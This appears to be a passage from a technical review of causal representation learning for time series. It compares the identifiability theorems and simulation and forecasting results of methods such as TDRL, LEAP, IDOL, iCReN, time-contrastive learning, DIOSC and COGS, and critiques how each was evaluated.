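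The latent variables are unidentifiable when the past affects only their means and their noise is independent and Gaussian with constant variance. Yao, Chen and Zhang show that one can divide each latent variable by the standard deviation of its noise, rotate the results by any angle, and get variables that satisfy all the same requirements. This works because independent Gaussian noise of equal variance is still independent and Gaussian after rotation.

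If the noise level depends on the past, the third derivative becomes (2/σ_k³) · ∂σ_k/∂w_l, and the condition can hold, provided the noise levels of different variables respond differently to the past. The condition also holds for linear dynamics with some non-Gaussian noise. Yao, Chen and Zhang prove this for noise densities proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^β) with β > 2 and β ≠ 3 (β = 2 is the Gaussian), as long as every latent variable has at least one lagged parent.

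They argue that real noise is very unlikely to be perfectly Gaussian. That is surely true, but with a finite recording, how far the noise is from Gaussian also matters. If the noise is nearly Gaussian and its level nearly constant, a rotated solution fits almost as well as the true one, and telling them apart could take an enormous amount of data.

### The estimator

TDRL searches for the encoder with a variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network maps x_t to the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over ẑ_t, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct x_t from a sample of that distribution. Training minimises

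reconstruction error + β · average of [ log q(ẑ_t | x_t) − log p(ẑ_t | ẑ_{t−1}) ]

where β is now a weight, q is the encoder's distribution, and p is the prior, the distribution that the latent variables ought to follow. A standard VAE fixes the prior in advance, usually as independent Gaussians with no reference to time, so it has no reason to prefer Z1 and Z2 to A and B. TDRL learns a prior that depends on the past.

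The form of this prior is unknown, so the method runs the transition backwards. For each latent variable, a small network r_k takes the current estimate ẑ_{k,t} and the past estimates, and outputs the noise ε̂_k that would have produced the current value. The usual formula for changing variables then gives the density:

log p(ẑ_t | ẑ_{t−1}) = Σ_k log p(ε̂_k) + Σ_k log |∂r_k/∂ẑ_{k,t}|

The last sum is the Jacobian term. Without it, r_k could output zero for every input and still appear to fit the data very well, because zero is the most likely value for noise centred on zero. The term prevents this because a constant r_k has a derivative of zero, which makes the log density minus infinity. When r_k is (ẑ_{k,t} − q_k)/σ_k, the derivative is 1/σ_k and the formula reduces to the ordinary Gaussian density.

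Each r_k takes only its own latent variable at time t as input, which builds conditional independence into the prior. When the dynamics differ between regimes, r_k also takes a short learned code for the regime. The user must supply the regime labels.

### What the related methods assume

The learned inverse transition comes from an earlier method, LEAP, which Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*. LEAP assumes that the causal functions stay fixed while the noise distributions change between labelled regimes. For n latent variables, its main theorem requires 2n + 1 regimes that differ enough. By that count, HAROOD would have enough periods for only one latent variable, and the WOODS electricity data would have enough for six. The requirement may be stricter than necessary. For eight latent variables the theorem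 requires 17 regimes, but LEAP recovered them about as well from 15 as from 20. A separate theorem requires no regimes but covers only linear dynamics with noise of the form above and β below 2.

TDRL can combine both sources of variation. Some of its latent variables may have fixed dynamics, some may have dynamics that change between regimes, and some may not depend on the past and instead represent overall changes in the recording, such as image noise in a video. TDRL can therefore use changes in the causal links, which LEAP's theory does not allow.

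CITRIS and its successor iCITRIS get their variation from interventions, and they assume a record of which latent variables were targeted at each step. A factory might keep such records for its valve settings, but they are not available for the joints of a person walking. In exchange for this assumption, as Yao, Chen and Zhang acknowledge, CITRIS does not restrict the form of the causal functions or the noise, and a latent variable can have several dimensions. iCITRIS also allows one latent variable to affect another within the same time step, provided an intervention cuts the targeted variable off from its causes in that step.

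Song and colleagues work without regime labels in NCTRL (2023) and CtrlNS (2024). NCTRL assumes that the regimes follow a Markov chain, so that the next regime depends only on the current one, and infers the regimes together with the latent variables. CtrlNS replaces the Markov assumption with the assumption that each regime has few causal links and that the links differ between regimes. This is compatible with the proof by Lin and colleagues that pooled data cannot replace environment labels, because both methods use the order of the data, which pooling discards, and add assumptions about the transitions.

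| Method | Source of variation | Labels needed | Same-time effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Noise changes between regimes | Regime | No |
| TDRL | The past, and optionally changing dynamics | None, or regime if dynamics change | No |
| CITRIS | Interventions | Intervention targets | No |
| iCITRIS | Interventions that cut same-time links | Intervention targets | Yes |
| NCTRL | Regimes that follow a Markov chain | None | No |
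| CtrlNS | Regimes with different sparse links | None | No |
| IDOL | The past, with sparse links | None | Yes |

### Same-time effects and sparsity

Slow sampling often produces same-time effects, as in the weekly records of sleep and stress. In LEAP's tests, these effects clearly damaged the recovery of the latent variables. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed IDOL in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*. It allows same-time effects without requiring interventions. Their standard example is a moving body, where the knee constrains the ankle at the same instant.

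When latent variables affect each other within the same time step, they are no longer independent given the past, so an encoder cannot use that independence to recover them. IDOL instead uses a Markov network, in which two variables are neighbours if they remain dependent given all the others. The variability condition also becomes stricter. The past must now change the latent distribution in 2n + |E| linearly independent ways, where |E| is the number of edges in the network. Even then, a recovered variable may still be a mixture of neighbouring ones.

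Sparsity helps separate the variables that are still blended. Li and colleagues call z_j an intimate neighbour of z_i if z_j is a neighbour of z_i and of all z_i's other neighbours. A variable with no intimate neighbours is identifiable. In a chain where hip affects knee and knee affects ankle, all at the same instant, the hip's only neighbour is the knee. The knee is therefore an intimate neighbour of the hip, and the two can blend. If the previous hip position affects the current hip but not the current knee, the hip gains a neighbour that the knee lacks, which separates them. The next ankle position can separate the ankle from the knee in the same way. IDOL therefore models several consecutive steps together and favours the solution with the fewest edges among those that fit the data.

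To recover the direction of same-time links as well, IDOL needs any two linked variables to have different sets of lagged parents. In the estimator, each r_k may also depend on other current latent variables. The loss penalizes the absolute values of r_k's derivatives, which pushes unnecessary links towards zero.

IDOL does not cover every model with sparse links. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) shows that IDOL's variability condition cannot hold in a model with same-time links if each noise term is a function of the current state plus a function of the past. All linear models with same-time effects have this form. The paper's own contrastive method, iCReN, has the same limitation.

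### Scores on simulated data

The usual measure of success is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, one computes the absolute correlation between every true latent variable and every learned one, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages the matched correlations. Rank correlations replace ordinary ones if the learned variables may be non-linear transformations of the true ones. A perfect recovery scores 1, but a useless one can score well above 0. In the wrist example, A and B each have a correlation of 0.71 with both effort and the strap, so a model that learned this complete blend would have an MCC of 0.71. Calculating the MCC requires the true latent variables, so the main tests use simulations.

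Yao, Chen and Zhang simulated eight latent variables (nine in the mixed setting) with two time lags and passed them through a random three-layer network. The fixed setting has 100,000 data points. The changing setting has 20 segments of 7,500 points each, and the causal strengths differ between segments. The mixed setting combines six variables with fixed dynamics, two with changing dynamics and one that depends only on the segment. The table gives averages over three random seeds. KVAE is a state-space model with no identifiability guarantee, and β-VAE does not model time.

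| Method | Fixed | Changing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDRL | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.993 |
| LEAP | – | 0.726 | 0.657 |
| KVAE | 0.832 | 0.711 | 0.632 |
| β-VAE | 0.353 | 0.523 | 0.433 |

TDRL clearly does best, but its scores are weaker support for its theory than they seem. In the changing setting, the noise is additive and Gaussian, and only the causal strengths are said to vary. If the noise variances are the same in all 20 segments, a single rotation of the latent variables fits every segment equally well, so the variables are not identifiable. In the fixed setting, the noise is multiplied by the average of the lagged latent variables. If all eight latent variables share the same average, as the description suggests, the ratios between their noise levels never change, and a rotation fits equally well there too. TDRL recovered the variables anyway, so something outside the theorem, perhaps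 the design of the networks, probably helped it find the right solution.

LEAP's tests show how much each part of the estimator contributes. With eight latent variables and changing noise, a plain β-VAE had an MCC of 0.446. Adding the learned transition prior raised it to 0.721, and modelling the noise separately in each regime raised it to 0.939. Adding a classifier trained to tell the estimated noise from shuffled noise, which pushes the noise terms towards independence, raised it to 0.983. Most of the gain came from using the past and the regime labels, as the theory would predict.

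Li, Shen and colleagues tested IDOL on six datasets with 3 to 16 latent variables, one lag and 100,000 short sequences each. IDOL scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the five that satisfy its assumptions. Three of the datasets have eight latent variables and differ only in their links, which makes for an informative comparison:

| Lagged links | Same-time links | IDOL's MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable to itself only | Chain | 0.980 |
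| Every variable to every other | None | 0.977 |
| Every variable to every other | Chain | 0.787 |

IDOL can handle either dense lagged links or a chain of same-time links, but it struggles when both are present, because then no past variable affects one member of a linked pair without affecting the other. This matches the theoretical limit.

Other parts of the evaluation are less convincing. On the smallest dataset, IDOL scored 0.965 and TDRL, which cannot represent same-time effects, scored 0.942. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across TDRL's three runs. With 16 latent variables the gap was large, 0.975 to 0.590. Li and colleagues gave iCITRIS random intervention labels instead of the real ones it requires, so the comparison with it shows little. Removing the sparsity penalty, which they call crucial, lowered the MCC only from 0.860 to 0.850, with standard deviations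 of about 0.05.

### From latent variables to causes of the target

Identifying the latent variables does not show which of them cause the target Y, because Y appears nowhere in TDRL's model or loss. The theorem guarantees that effort and strap looseness end up in separate columns, but the columns are unlabeled and in arbitrary order, and the causal graph covers only the links among them. TDRL therefore cannot distinguish a cause of Y from an effect of Y or from a variable unrelated to Y. Yao, Chen and Zhang leave forecasting and transfer to new environments for future work.

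Leaving the target Y out of the latent variables can undermine their recovery. For example, walking moves the arms and legs at the same time. If the activity is the target and is left out, it becomes a hidden common cause of arm and leg movement, so their noise terms are no longer independent.

Separate columns make it possible to use a method such as ICP, but it would still need suitably varied environments and have to work despite imperfect recovery. If a learned variable has a correlation of 0.95 with effort, about 10% of its variance comes from elsewhere, possibly from the strap. With enough data, an invariance test could detect that remainder and reject the right variable.

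## Contrastive learning under independence constraints

TDRL and IDOL learn latent variables by reconstructing the signal. Contrastive methods instead train the network on a classification task that needs no human labels, such as predicting which part of a recording a data point came from. This task can only reveal how the data distributions differ, so a method must also assume some kind of independence to recover the individual latent variables. The methods below assume either that the transition noise is independent, or only that every combination of latent values can occur.

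### Guessing the segment

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced time-contrastive learning (TCL). TCL cuts a series into segments, labels each data point with its segment number, and trains a network to predict that number. The network's last hidden layer computes features h(x), and a linear classifier turns them into a prediction. After training, the user discards the classifier and keeps the features.

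With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and segments of equal length, the classifier's log-odds for segment τ against segment 1 become

w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p_1(x)

where p_τ is the density of the data in segment τ. For example, suppose the data are a single Gaussian noise variable e with mean 0, whose variance is 1 in segment 1 and 4 in segment 2. Apart from a shared constant, the log densities are −e²/2 and −e²/8 − log 2, so the optimal log-odds for segment 2 are

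(1/2 − 1/8)e² − log 2 = 0.375e² − 0.693

At e = 0, segment 1 is twice as likely as segment 2. At e = ±3, segment 2 is about 15 times as likely, and the odds are even at e = ±1.36. Even the best possible classifier is right only 66% of the time, so low accuracy does not mean that training has failed. Because the last layer is linear, the network can produce these log-odds only if one of its features is a linear function of e².

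The sign of e is lost, since 2 and −2 give the same log-odds. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that one can recover it when the mixing function is invertible, but warn that their procedure may be very difficult to implement.

### Why the classifier needs independence

Suppose the data are an unknown mixture of two noise variables, e₁ for muscular effort and e₂ for the looseness of the strap. The classifier still learns a ratio of densities, which is the same for any choice of latent variables because the Jacobian determinant from the change of variables cancels. So we cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the latent variables are e₁ and e₂ or the blends A and B.

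Independence supplies the reason. If e₁ and e₂ are independent in every segment, the log-odds are a sum of one term for each, with no joint term. With variances of 1 in segment 1, and v₁ and v₂ in another segment, they are

½(1 − 1/v₁)e₁² + ½(1 − 1/v₂)e₂² − ½ log(v₁v₂)

Each segment gives a different weighted sum of e₁² and e₂², so the features must be linear combinations of these two squares. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for unmixing linear combinations of independent non-Gaussian variables, can then separate the two squares.

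This works only if the variances change differently from each other. If both rise from 1 to 4 together, the log-odds are 0.375(e₁² + e₂²) − 1.386, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation of the two variables fits equally well. For n latent variables, the theorem requires at least n + 1 segments, with variances that change in n linearly independent ways. The four periods in HAROOD would be enough for three variables.

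A variable with the same distribution in every segment contributes nothing to the log-odds, so TCL drops it. Hyvärinen and Morioka present this as a useful way to reduce dimensionality. AdaRNN does the opposite, suppressing whatever differs between periods. Neither criterion involves the target, so either method could keep or remove a direct cause of it.

### Matched and shuffled pairs

Segments are only one way to set up the contrast. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, pair each observation x with an auxiliary variable u, which can be the time, a label or the recent past. They then shuffle the values of u to create false pairs and train a network to tell the true pairs from the false ones. The network's log-odds have the form

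ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψ_n(h_n(x), u)

so each feature h_i interacts with u separately. At the optimum, the log-odds equal log p(x | u) − log p(x), again a ratio of densities. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists TCL as one case of this framework. In another, u is a second view of the same thing, such as a recording from a different sensor.

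Here the latent variables have to be independent only given the auxiliary variable u. Suppose hot weather makes people exert themselves less and also makes the strap slip. Effort and looseness are then correlated over the year, but they can still satisfy the assumption if u is temperature.

The variability condition resembles TDRL's. There must be 2n + 1 values of u at which the slopes and curvatures of the latent log densities differ in 2n linearly independent ways. It fails if u changes each distribution in only one respect, for instance by shifting the mean of a Gaussian and leaving its variance alone. In that case a linear blend remains, as in TCL. (Hyvärinen and colleagues also call a Gaussian with changing mean and variance too simple, but their own condition appears to allow it.)

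Latent variables that cause one another are usually dependent even when u is known, but their noise terms can be independent. *Independent Innovation Analysis for Nonlinear Vector Autoregressive Process* (Morioka, Hälvä and Hyvärinen, 2020) therefore introduces a method for estimating the noise terms, called independent innovation analysis (IIA). It assumes that each observation is a function of the previous one and of independent noise terms, whose distributions change with u. The noise can enter through almost any smooth function, whereas most earlier models assume it is additive. IIA recovers the noise terms up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each.

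Economists often want to recover the noise itself, because they study how an unexpected shock spreads through an economy. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) applies the method to one of their standard models. The noise is seldom enough for prediction, because it includes only what the past did not determine. If a runner's effort builds up over several minutes, the noise at each step leaves out the effort carried over from earlier steps.

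### iCReN: from noise to latent states

Yamada and colleagues extended IIA from noise to latent states and the causal links between them. Their method, iCReN, assumes, as LEAP does, that only the noise distributions change with the auxiliary variable, so every environment is a soft intervention on the noise alone. This assumption covers a season in which people exert themselves more erratically, but not a firmware update that changes the readings by altering the mixing function, or a drug that changes how the heart responds to exercise. The model allows same-time links as long as they form no loops, but it excludes hidden common causes.

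The network has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each observation into estimated latent states.
2. An inverse transition function, like IDOL's, computes the noise from the current and past states.
3. A classifier uses this noise, along with a summary of the past states, to predict the auxiliary variable.

For Gaussian noise, the classifier's score for environment u is

Σ_i ( a_ui · ε̂_i + c_ui · ε̂_i² ) + φ(past, u) + b_u

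where ε̂_i is the ith estimated noise term and a, b, c and φ are learned. In the example with variances 1 and 4, the solution is c = 0.375 and b = −0.693, with everything else at zero. No product of two noise terms appears in the score, and this is how the independence assumption enters the network. The term φ is there because past states can also give away the environment.

This version, iCReN-T, needs discrete environments. A second version, iCReN-G, distinguishes matched from shuffled values of u and also works with continuous time. Neither needs a decoder.

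The classification loss does not pin down the latent states, however. If the encoder outputs a blend of knee and ankle positions, the inverse transition function can separate them before it computes the noise, and the classifier will do just as well. But separating them takes extra inputs. The noise in the knee's motion can be computed from one true state and the past, while with blended states it takes both. The full loss therefore discourages unnecessary inputs:

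L = L_contrastive + λ_s · (average size of the input weights) + λ_D · (penalty for loops)

The input weights multiply each state before it enters the inverse transition function, so a weight of zero removes a link. Same-time and lagged links have separate sets of weights, and the penalty is the sum of the two sets' average absolute values.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Yamada and colleagues prove that the latent states are identifiable under conditions close to IDOL's. The transition density must again vary in 2n + |E| linearly independent ways, or 14 for five variables in a chain. Changes in the past and in the auxiliary variable both count towards this total, so iCReN can handle some models with additive Gaussian noise that IDOL's theory rules out. Intimate neighbours must again differ in their links to the past or future. The learned graph must also have no more edges than the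 true one, which is why iCReN uses a sparsity penalty.

Their other theorem covers the causal links. Suppose that

knee = k(past) + ε₁

ankle = a(knee, past) + ε₂

Solving for the noise gives ε₁ = knee − k(past) and ε₂ = ankle − a(knee, past). If the knee position changes while the ankle and the past stay fixed, ε₂ changes, which reveals the link from knee to ankle. In general, variable j is a direct cause of variable i exactly when the noise of i, written as a function of the states, has a non-zero derivative with respect to j.

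The recovered noise terms come in arbitrary order, so one also has to match each term to its variable. Here ε₁ depends on only one current state, the knee, so it must belong to the knee, and ε₂ must belong to the ankle. Yamada and colleagues show that exactly one such matching exists whenever the same-time links form no loops. The theorem also requires at least two aspects of each noise distribution to vary between environments, such as its mean and its variance.

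### Recovery on simulated data

The main simulation has five latent variables, linked in a chain within each time step and by lagged links across time steps. The means and variances of their Gaussian noise change between 256 environments, each with 256 time steps. In a second simulation, the noise changes smoothly over one long series. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the recovered links match the true ones. The values are averages over ten runs.

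| Method | MCC, separate environments | MCC, smooth change | F1 of same-time links, separate environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCReN-T | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| iCReN-G | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.700 |
| G-CaRL | 0.764 | 0.762 | – |
| β-VAE | 0.482 | 0.473 | – |
| IDOL | 0.468 | 0.534 | 0.225 |
| CtrlNS | 0.432 | 0.398 | – |
| LEAP | 0.373 | 0.365 | – |

iCReN's lead over LEAP and IDOL is very large, but the data are unfavourable to both. LEAP assumes no same-time links, and IDOL receives no environment labels. They do no better overall than the β-VAE, which doesn't even model time. A more informative comparison is with G-CaRL, another contrastive method, which works with groups of observed variables (here the current and the previous time step) and uses no environment labels either. It reached 0.76.

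The F1 scores are slightly inflated because the evaluation uses each variable's true number of links to decide how many of the strongest links to keep. Nobody would know that number in practice.

Recovery also gets worse with more latent variables. iCReN-T's MCC fell to 0.860 with eight and 0.792 with 16, where the F1 score for same-time links was 0.140. Making the causal functions linear, which the theory excludes, left the MCC at 0.913 but cut the same-time F1 score to 0.275. The use of 256 environments with known labels is another concern, because the WOODS electricity data has only 13, and Yamada and colleagues do not report results with a dozen.

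Removing the sparsity penalty did not lower the scores. With five latent variables, the MCC went from 0.951 to 0.955 and the same-time F1 score from 0.950 to 1.000. With eight, the F1 score rose from 0.743 to 0.900. With neither penalty, the MCC was still 0.955, although nothing in the remaining loss favours the true states over an invertible blend of them. As with TDRL, the method works in simulation for reasons that its theorem does not cover. One reason may be the limited size of the networks.

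### Forecasts of walking and weather

No one knows the true latent variables in real recordings, so Yamada and colleagues tested whether iCReN's representation helps with forecasting. They trained each encoder, froze it, and trained a small forecasting network on its output.

The first dataset records the positions of 12 markers on the hips and legs of people on a treadmill. Training used slow and fast walking, and the test used a "comfortable" speed and five people who were not in the training data. The models used about one second of movement to predict the next two. iCReN had the lowest error at every horizon. At 0.48 seconds its average error was 42.1 mm, against 43.4 mm for the β-VAE. At 1.92 seconds it was 107.3 mm, against 113.2 mm for LEAP and 124.0 mm for the β-VAE.

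A comfortable speed presumably lies between slow and fast, so this is a fairly mild shift. The phase of the step is also an awkward auxiliary variable, because Yamada and colleagues computed it from the times when the right foot lands, and the movement itself determines those times. Knowing when the foot will next land gives information about several noise terms at once, which can make them dependent.

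The weather data cover eight regions with five cities each. The encoders learned from temperature, pressure, wind and rain between 1981 and 2013. iCReN also used the month, the part of the month and the time of day as its auxiliary variable. The task was to predict relative humidity three hours ahead in 2018–2020. Persistence, in the last column, repeats the latest humidity reading.

| Region | iCReN | IDOL | β-VAE | Persistence |
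|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeastern Australia | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.477 |
| Canada | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.373 |
| China | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.561 | 0.356 |
| France | 0.422 | 0.438 | 0.445 | 0.434 |
| Germany | 0.474 | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Japan | 0.414 | 0.440 | 0.426 | 0.446 |
| South Korea | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.374 |
| US Atlantic coast | 0.427 | 0.440 | 0.416 | 0.334 |

Among the learned representations, iCReN had the lowest squared error in five regions, the β-VAE in two and IDOL in one. But averaged over the regions, iCReN's error was only about 2% below the β-VAE's, even though on simulated data iCReN had scored 0.95 for recovering the latent variables and the β-VAE 0.48. Either recovering these variables matters little for this forecast, or iCReN did not recover them here.

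Persistence beat every learned method in four regions and had the lowest average error overall. The comparison is not quite fair because persistence uses past humidity readings that the encoders never received, although a forecaster would have them.

It is also hard to credit iCReN's small advantage to contrastive learning. For the real data, Yamada and colleagues added a decoder and a reconstruction loss with a weight of 1, while the contrastive loss had a weight of 0.001 on the treadmill data and 0.005 on the weather data. The raw sizes of the two losses may differ, but without a run that omits the contrastive term, its contribution is unknown.

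### Independence of support

Independent noise excludes a very common situation, in which something unrecorded drives two latent variables at once. Consider a washing machine and a dishwasher in a home where someone does all the chores together. Each machine runs in half of the recorded windows, and the two agree 90% of the time:

| | Dishwasher on | Dishwasher off |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machine on | 45% | 5% |
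| Washing machine off | 5% | 45% |

The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. Two variables have independent support if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, regardless of how often each combination occurs. For example, suppose two binary variables each take either value half the time and have a correlation of 0.8. They are far from independent, since independence would require each of the four combinations to occur 25% of the time, but they have independent support because all four combinations occur.

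*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) derives independent support from two causal assumptions. The first is that the latent variables do not affect one another, though they may share hidden causes. The second is that no value of these common causes makes any latent value impossible (positivity). Some combinations of latent values may then be rare, but all remain possible, so the support is independent.

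Requiring independent support can expose a blend of variables without using environments or time order. Suppose a model learned the sum and difference of the two machines' states, each of which is 0 or 1. The sum could be 0, 1 or 2, and the difference −1, 0 or 1. Independent support would require all nine combinations, but only four occur. For example, a sum of 2 forces the difference to be 0. Similarly, if two continuous variables fill a rectangle, their sum and difference fill a tilted shape, so the range of one depends on the value of the other.

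The argument relies on boundaries, so it fails for variables that have none. The Gaussian versions of effort and strap looseness fill the whole plane, and so do the blends A and B. Even with boundaries, the argument can fail. If the latent variables fill a square, the points inside a central disc can be rotated about its centre, most near the centre and not at all at the rim. The new variables still fill the square, but inside the disc each depends on both of the originals. Wang and Jordan exclude such cases with extra assumptions, including that the pattern of dependence between any two candidate representations is the same everywhere. In an added note, they thank five researchers for a counterexample to an earlier version of their theorem.

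Using the idea in training requires a measure of how far the support is from independent. Wang and Jordan use the largest distance from any point in the full set of combinations to the nearest point that occurs in the data, which is a version of the Hausdorff distance. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) penalises this distance for pairs of latent variables. Adding the penalty to existing methods improved the separation of latent variables by more than 60% on some benchmarks where correlations changed. It also improved generalisation to new distributions, particularly under larger shifts.

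Training uses small batches, which often lack the rare combinations. In the two-machine example, about 31% of random batches of 16 windows contain all four combinations, compared with 93% of batches of 64. When a batch lacks a combination, even the correct representation is penalized.

### DIOSC and household electricity

*Disentangling Time Series Representations via Contrastive Independence-of-Support on l-Variational Inference* (Oublal, Ladjal and colleagues, 2024) applies independence of support to time series. Its method, DIOSC, takes a home's total electricity use and estimates how much each appliance contributed. The latent representation has a separate block of numbers, z_m, for each appliance m, and further blocks for unknown sources.

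Like Wang and Jordan, they define independence of support as a joint support equal to the product of the separate ones. Their theorem assumes that the true latent variables have this property, that every pair of learned variables does too, and that positivity holds. Under these assumptions, the learned variables match the true ones up to order, scale and a constant shift.

That conclusion is stronger than TDRL's or iCReN's, which allow any invertible transformation of each variable, and the stated assumptions do not seem to justify it. If a latent variable ranges from 0 to 1, its square has the same range, and a flexible decoder can undo the squaring. The support remains independent, but the learned variable is no longer a linear function of the true one. Some other part of the training objective would have to rule this out.

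DIOSC does not measure the support directly. Its regulariser has two terms based on the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

Σ_m Σ cos(z_m, z_m⁻)² + Σ_m Σ (1 − cos(z_m, z_m⁺))²

In the first term, z_m comes from a window in which appliance m is running and z_m⁻ from one in which it is not, so the loss pushes the two vectors towards a right angle. In the second term, z_m⁺ comes from another window in which appliance m is running, or from an altered copy of z_m's window, and the loss pushes z_m and z_m⁺ to align. The alterations include cropping, blanking out a few time steps and adding noise.

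Neither term compares one appliance's block with another's or checks which combinations occur. Oublal and colleagues argue that contrasting windows in this way has the same effect as comparing the support with the full set of combinations. This is partly right. If the dishwasher's block copied the state of the washing machine, it would be wrong in the 10% of windows where the two disagree, and the loss would rise. But the loss would rise because training uses labels that show which appliances are running. The reconstruction loss also compares the output with the measured use of each appliance, so much of the information that separates the blocks comes from labels.

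### DIOSC's errors and where the improvement comes from

Oublal and colleagues trained and tested on homes from different public datasets. In scenario A they trained on REFIT and tested on UK-DALE, in B they did the reverse, and in C they trained on REFIT and tested on REDD. They also sampled the training data so that chosen pairs of appliances were correlated, and tested on data without that correlation. The table gives the root-mean-square error with no added correlation and, after the slash, with the washing machine and dishwasher correlated. Bert4NILM is an existing model for this task, and β-TCVAE is a variant of the β-VAE that penalises statistical dependence between latent variables. "Hausdorff" is the support penalty described above.

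| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert4NILM | 56.4 / 72.1 | 57.9 / 73.4 | 58.3 / 71.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 43.2 / 50.9 | 45.7 / 51.7 | 45.1 / 51.2 |
| Hausdorff alone | 57.2 / 62.3 | 58.5 / 63.8 | 59.0 / 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE + Hausdorff | 24.3 / 28.9 | 25.9 / 29.8 | 25.9 / 30.4 |
| DIOSC | 19.6 / 24.0 | 21.4 / 24.9 | 19.6 / 27.0 |

DIOSC has the lowest error throughout. It beats Bert4NILM by 62–67%, but its lead over β-TCVAE with the Hausdorff penalty is 11–24%. (Some other entries in the original table are clearly misprints, so small differences deserve little weight.)

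DIOSC's advantage shrinks in relative terms when the training data are correlated, whereas it should grow if it came from tolerating correlation. Correlated training data raised DIOSC's error by 22% in scenario A, 17% in B and 38% in C. For β-TCVAE, which assumes independence, the increases were 18%, 13% and 13%. Most of DIOSC's lead is present without added correlation. Tolerance of correlation also does not readily explain why the Hausdorff penalty works so much better when combined with a method that penalises dependence than it does alone.

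An ablation table points to the network itself. DIOSC combines the regulariser with a deep variational autoencoder that has many levels of latent variables and uses attention to connect distant time steps. The table reports normalised errors:

| Model | Without the regulariser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Deep model, 8 levels | – | 0.50 |
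| Deep model, 16 levels | – | 0.49 |

Adding the regulariser to a simpler model changes almost nothing, while switching to the deep model nearly halves the error. Attention accounts for only a small part of that reduction, since the 8-level model without it still reached 0.54. The most important entries are missing, so one can't tell whether the regulariser helps the deep model. There is some indirect evidence that it does. When Oublal and colleagues tested different regularisers on the same deep model, trained on 80% of the labelled data, DIOSC did 14% better than the Hausdorff penalty.

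DIOSC has no structural causal model and estimates no causal links, although Wu and colleagues list it among causality-inspired methods and describe it as learning a causal representation under independence constraints. Oublal and colleagues, who introduced DIOSC, leave a version based on causal notions to future work. DIOSC also predicts against the causal direction, because it infers causes (the appliances) from their effect (the total on the meter).

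### What each constraint permits

Assuming independent noise still allows the latent variables to affect one another, at the same time step or later, and to be correlated as a result, but it rules out an unrecorded common cause. In the home with the two machines, a method like iCReN would need an auxiliary variable that records whatever makes someone do the chores, or a good proxy such as the day of the week. The method also fails if the noise distributions stay the same, if they all change together, or if an environment changes a mechanism instead of the noise.

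Independent support tolerates the unrecorded cause and requires neither environments nor changes over time. It fails when some combination of factor values is impossible. Wang and Jordan give the example of animal photographs, where a rabbit never appears against open sea. A heat pump that cannot heat and cool at the same time would cause the same problem in electricity data. The method cannot distinguish an impossible combination from one that is possible but absent from the training data.

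The support also gives little information about causal links. If strenuous effort usually loosens the strap but any looseness remains possible at any level of effort, the support is independent even though one variable causes the other. A method based on support could separate the two variables but could not find the link between them. iCReN is designed to find that link.

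## Selecting causal latent variables when environments are unlabelled

Once a model has recovered the latent variables, it still has to choose which of them to predict from. An invariance test could do this, but it needs environment labels, and *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) points out that time-series datasets rarely have them. In *COGS*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NCTRL, try to solve both problems at once with a window classifier of the same name. It recovers latent variables, predicts each window's class from some of them, and uses the rest to infer which environment the window came from.

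### From raw windows to latent variables

COGS takes over most of TDRL's model: an invertible mixing function, independent transition noise and no same-time effects. The transitions may differ between environments:

z_{i,t} = h_i( parents of z_{i,t} at earlier steps, θ_d, ε_{i,t} )

Here θ_d is a short learned code that stays constant within environment d. COGS estimates the latent variables much as TDRL does, with an encoder, a decoder and a learned transition prior.

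The identifiability theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt from TDRL, requires many environments with known labels and sufficiently different dynamics. COGS infers the labels from the same latent variables that the labels are supposed to help identify, so the theorem applies only if the inferred labels happen to be correct. Like TDRL, COGS also leaves the target out of its transition model, which is a problem because the target can be a hidden common cause of the latent variables.

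### A mask over the latent variables

For each latent variable Z_i, COGS learns a probability p_i that Z_i causes the target. These probabilities are the same for every window. During training, COGS draws a 1 with probability p_i, or a 0 otherwise, and multiplies Z_i by the result at every time step, so the variable is kept or removed for the whole window. A convolutional network extracts features from the variables that remain, and a classifier turns the features into a label.

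A draw of 0 or 1 gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. COGS therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax approximation, which adds random noise to the log probabilities and returns numbers between 0 and 1. (The published formula divides by a sum over all the latent variables, which would make them compete for a single place. The independent draws that the text describes would need a separate comparison of "in" and "out" for each variable.)

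The loss for this stage, apart from the terms for latent recovery, is

Σ_d L_d + β · Var_d(L_d) + λ · Σ_i p_i

where L_d is the average classification loss in environment d. The middle term is the V-REx penalty. The sum in the last term is the expected number of variables kept, so each extra variable costs λ.

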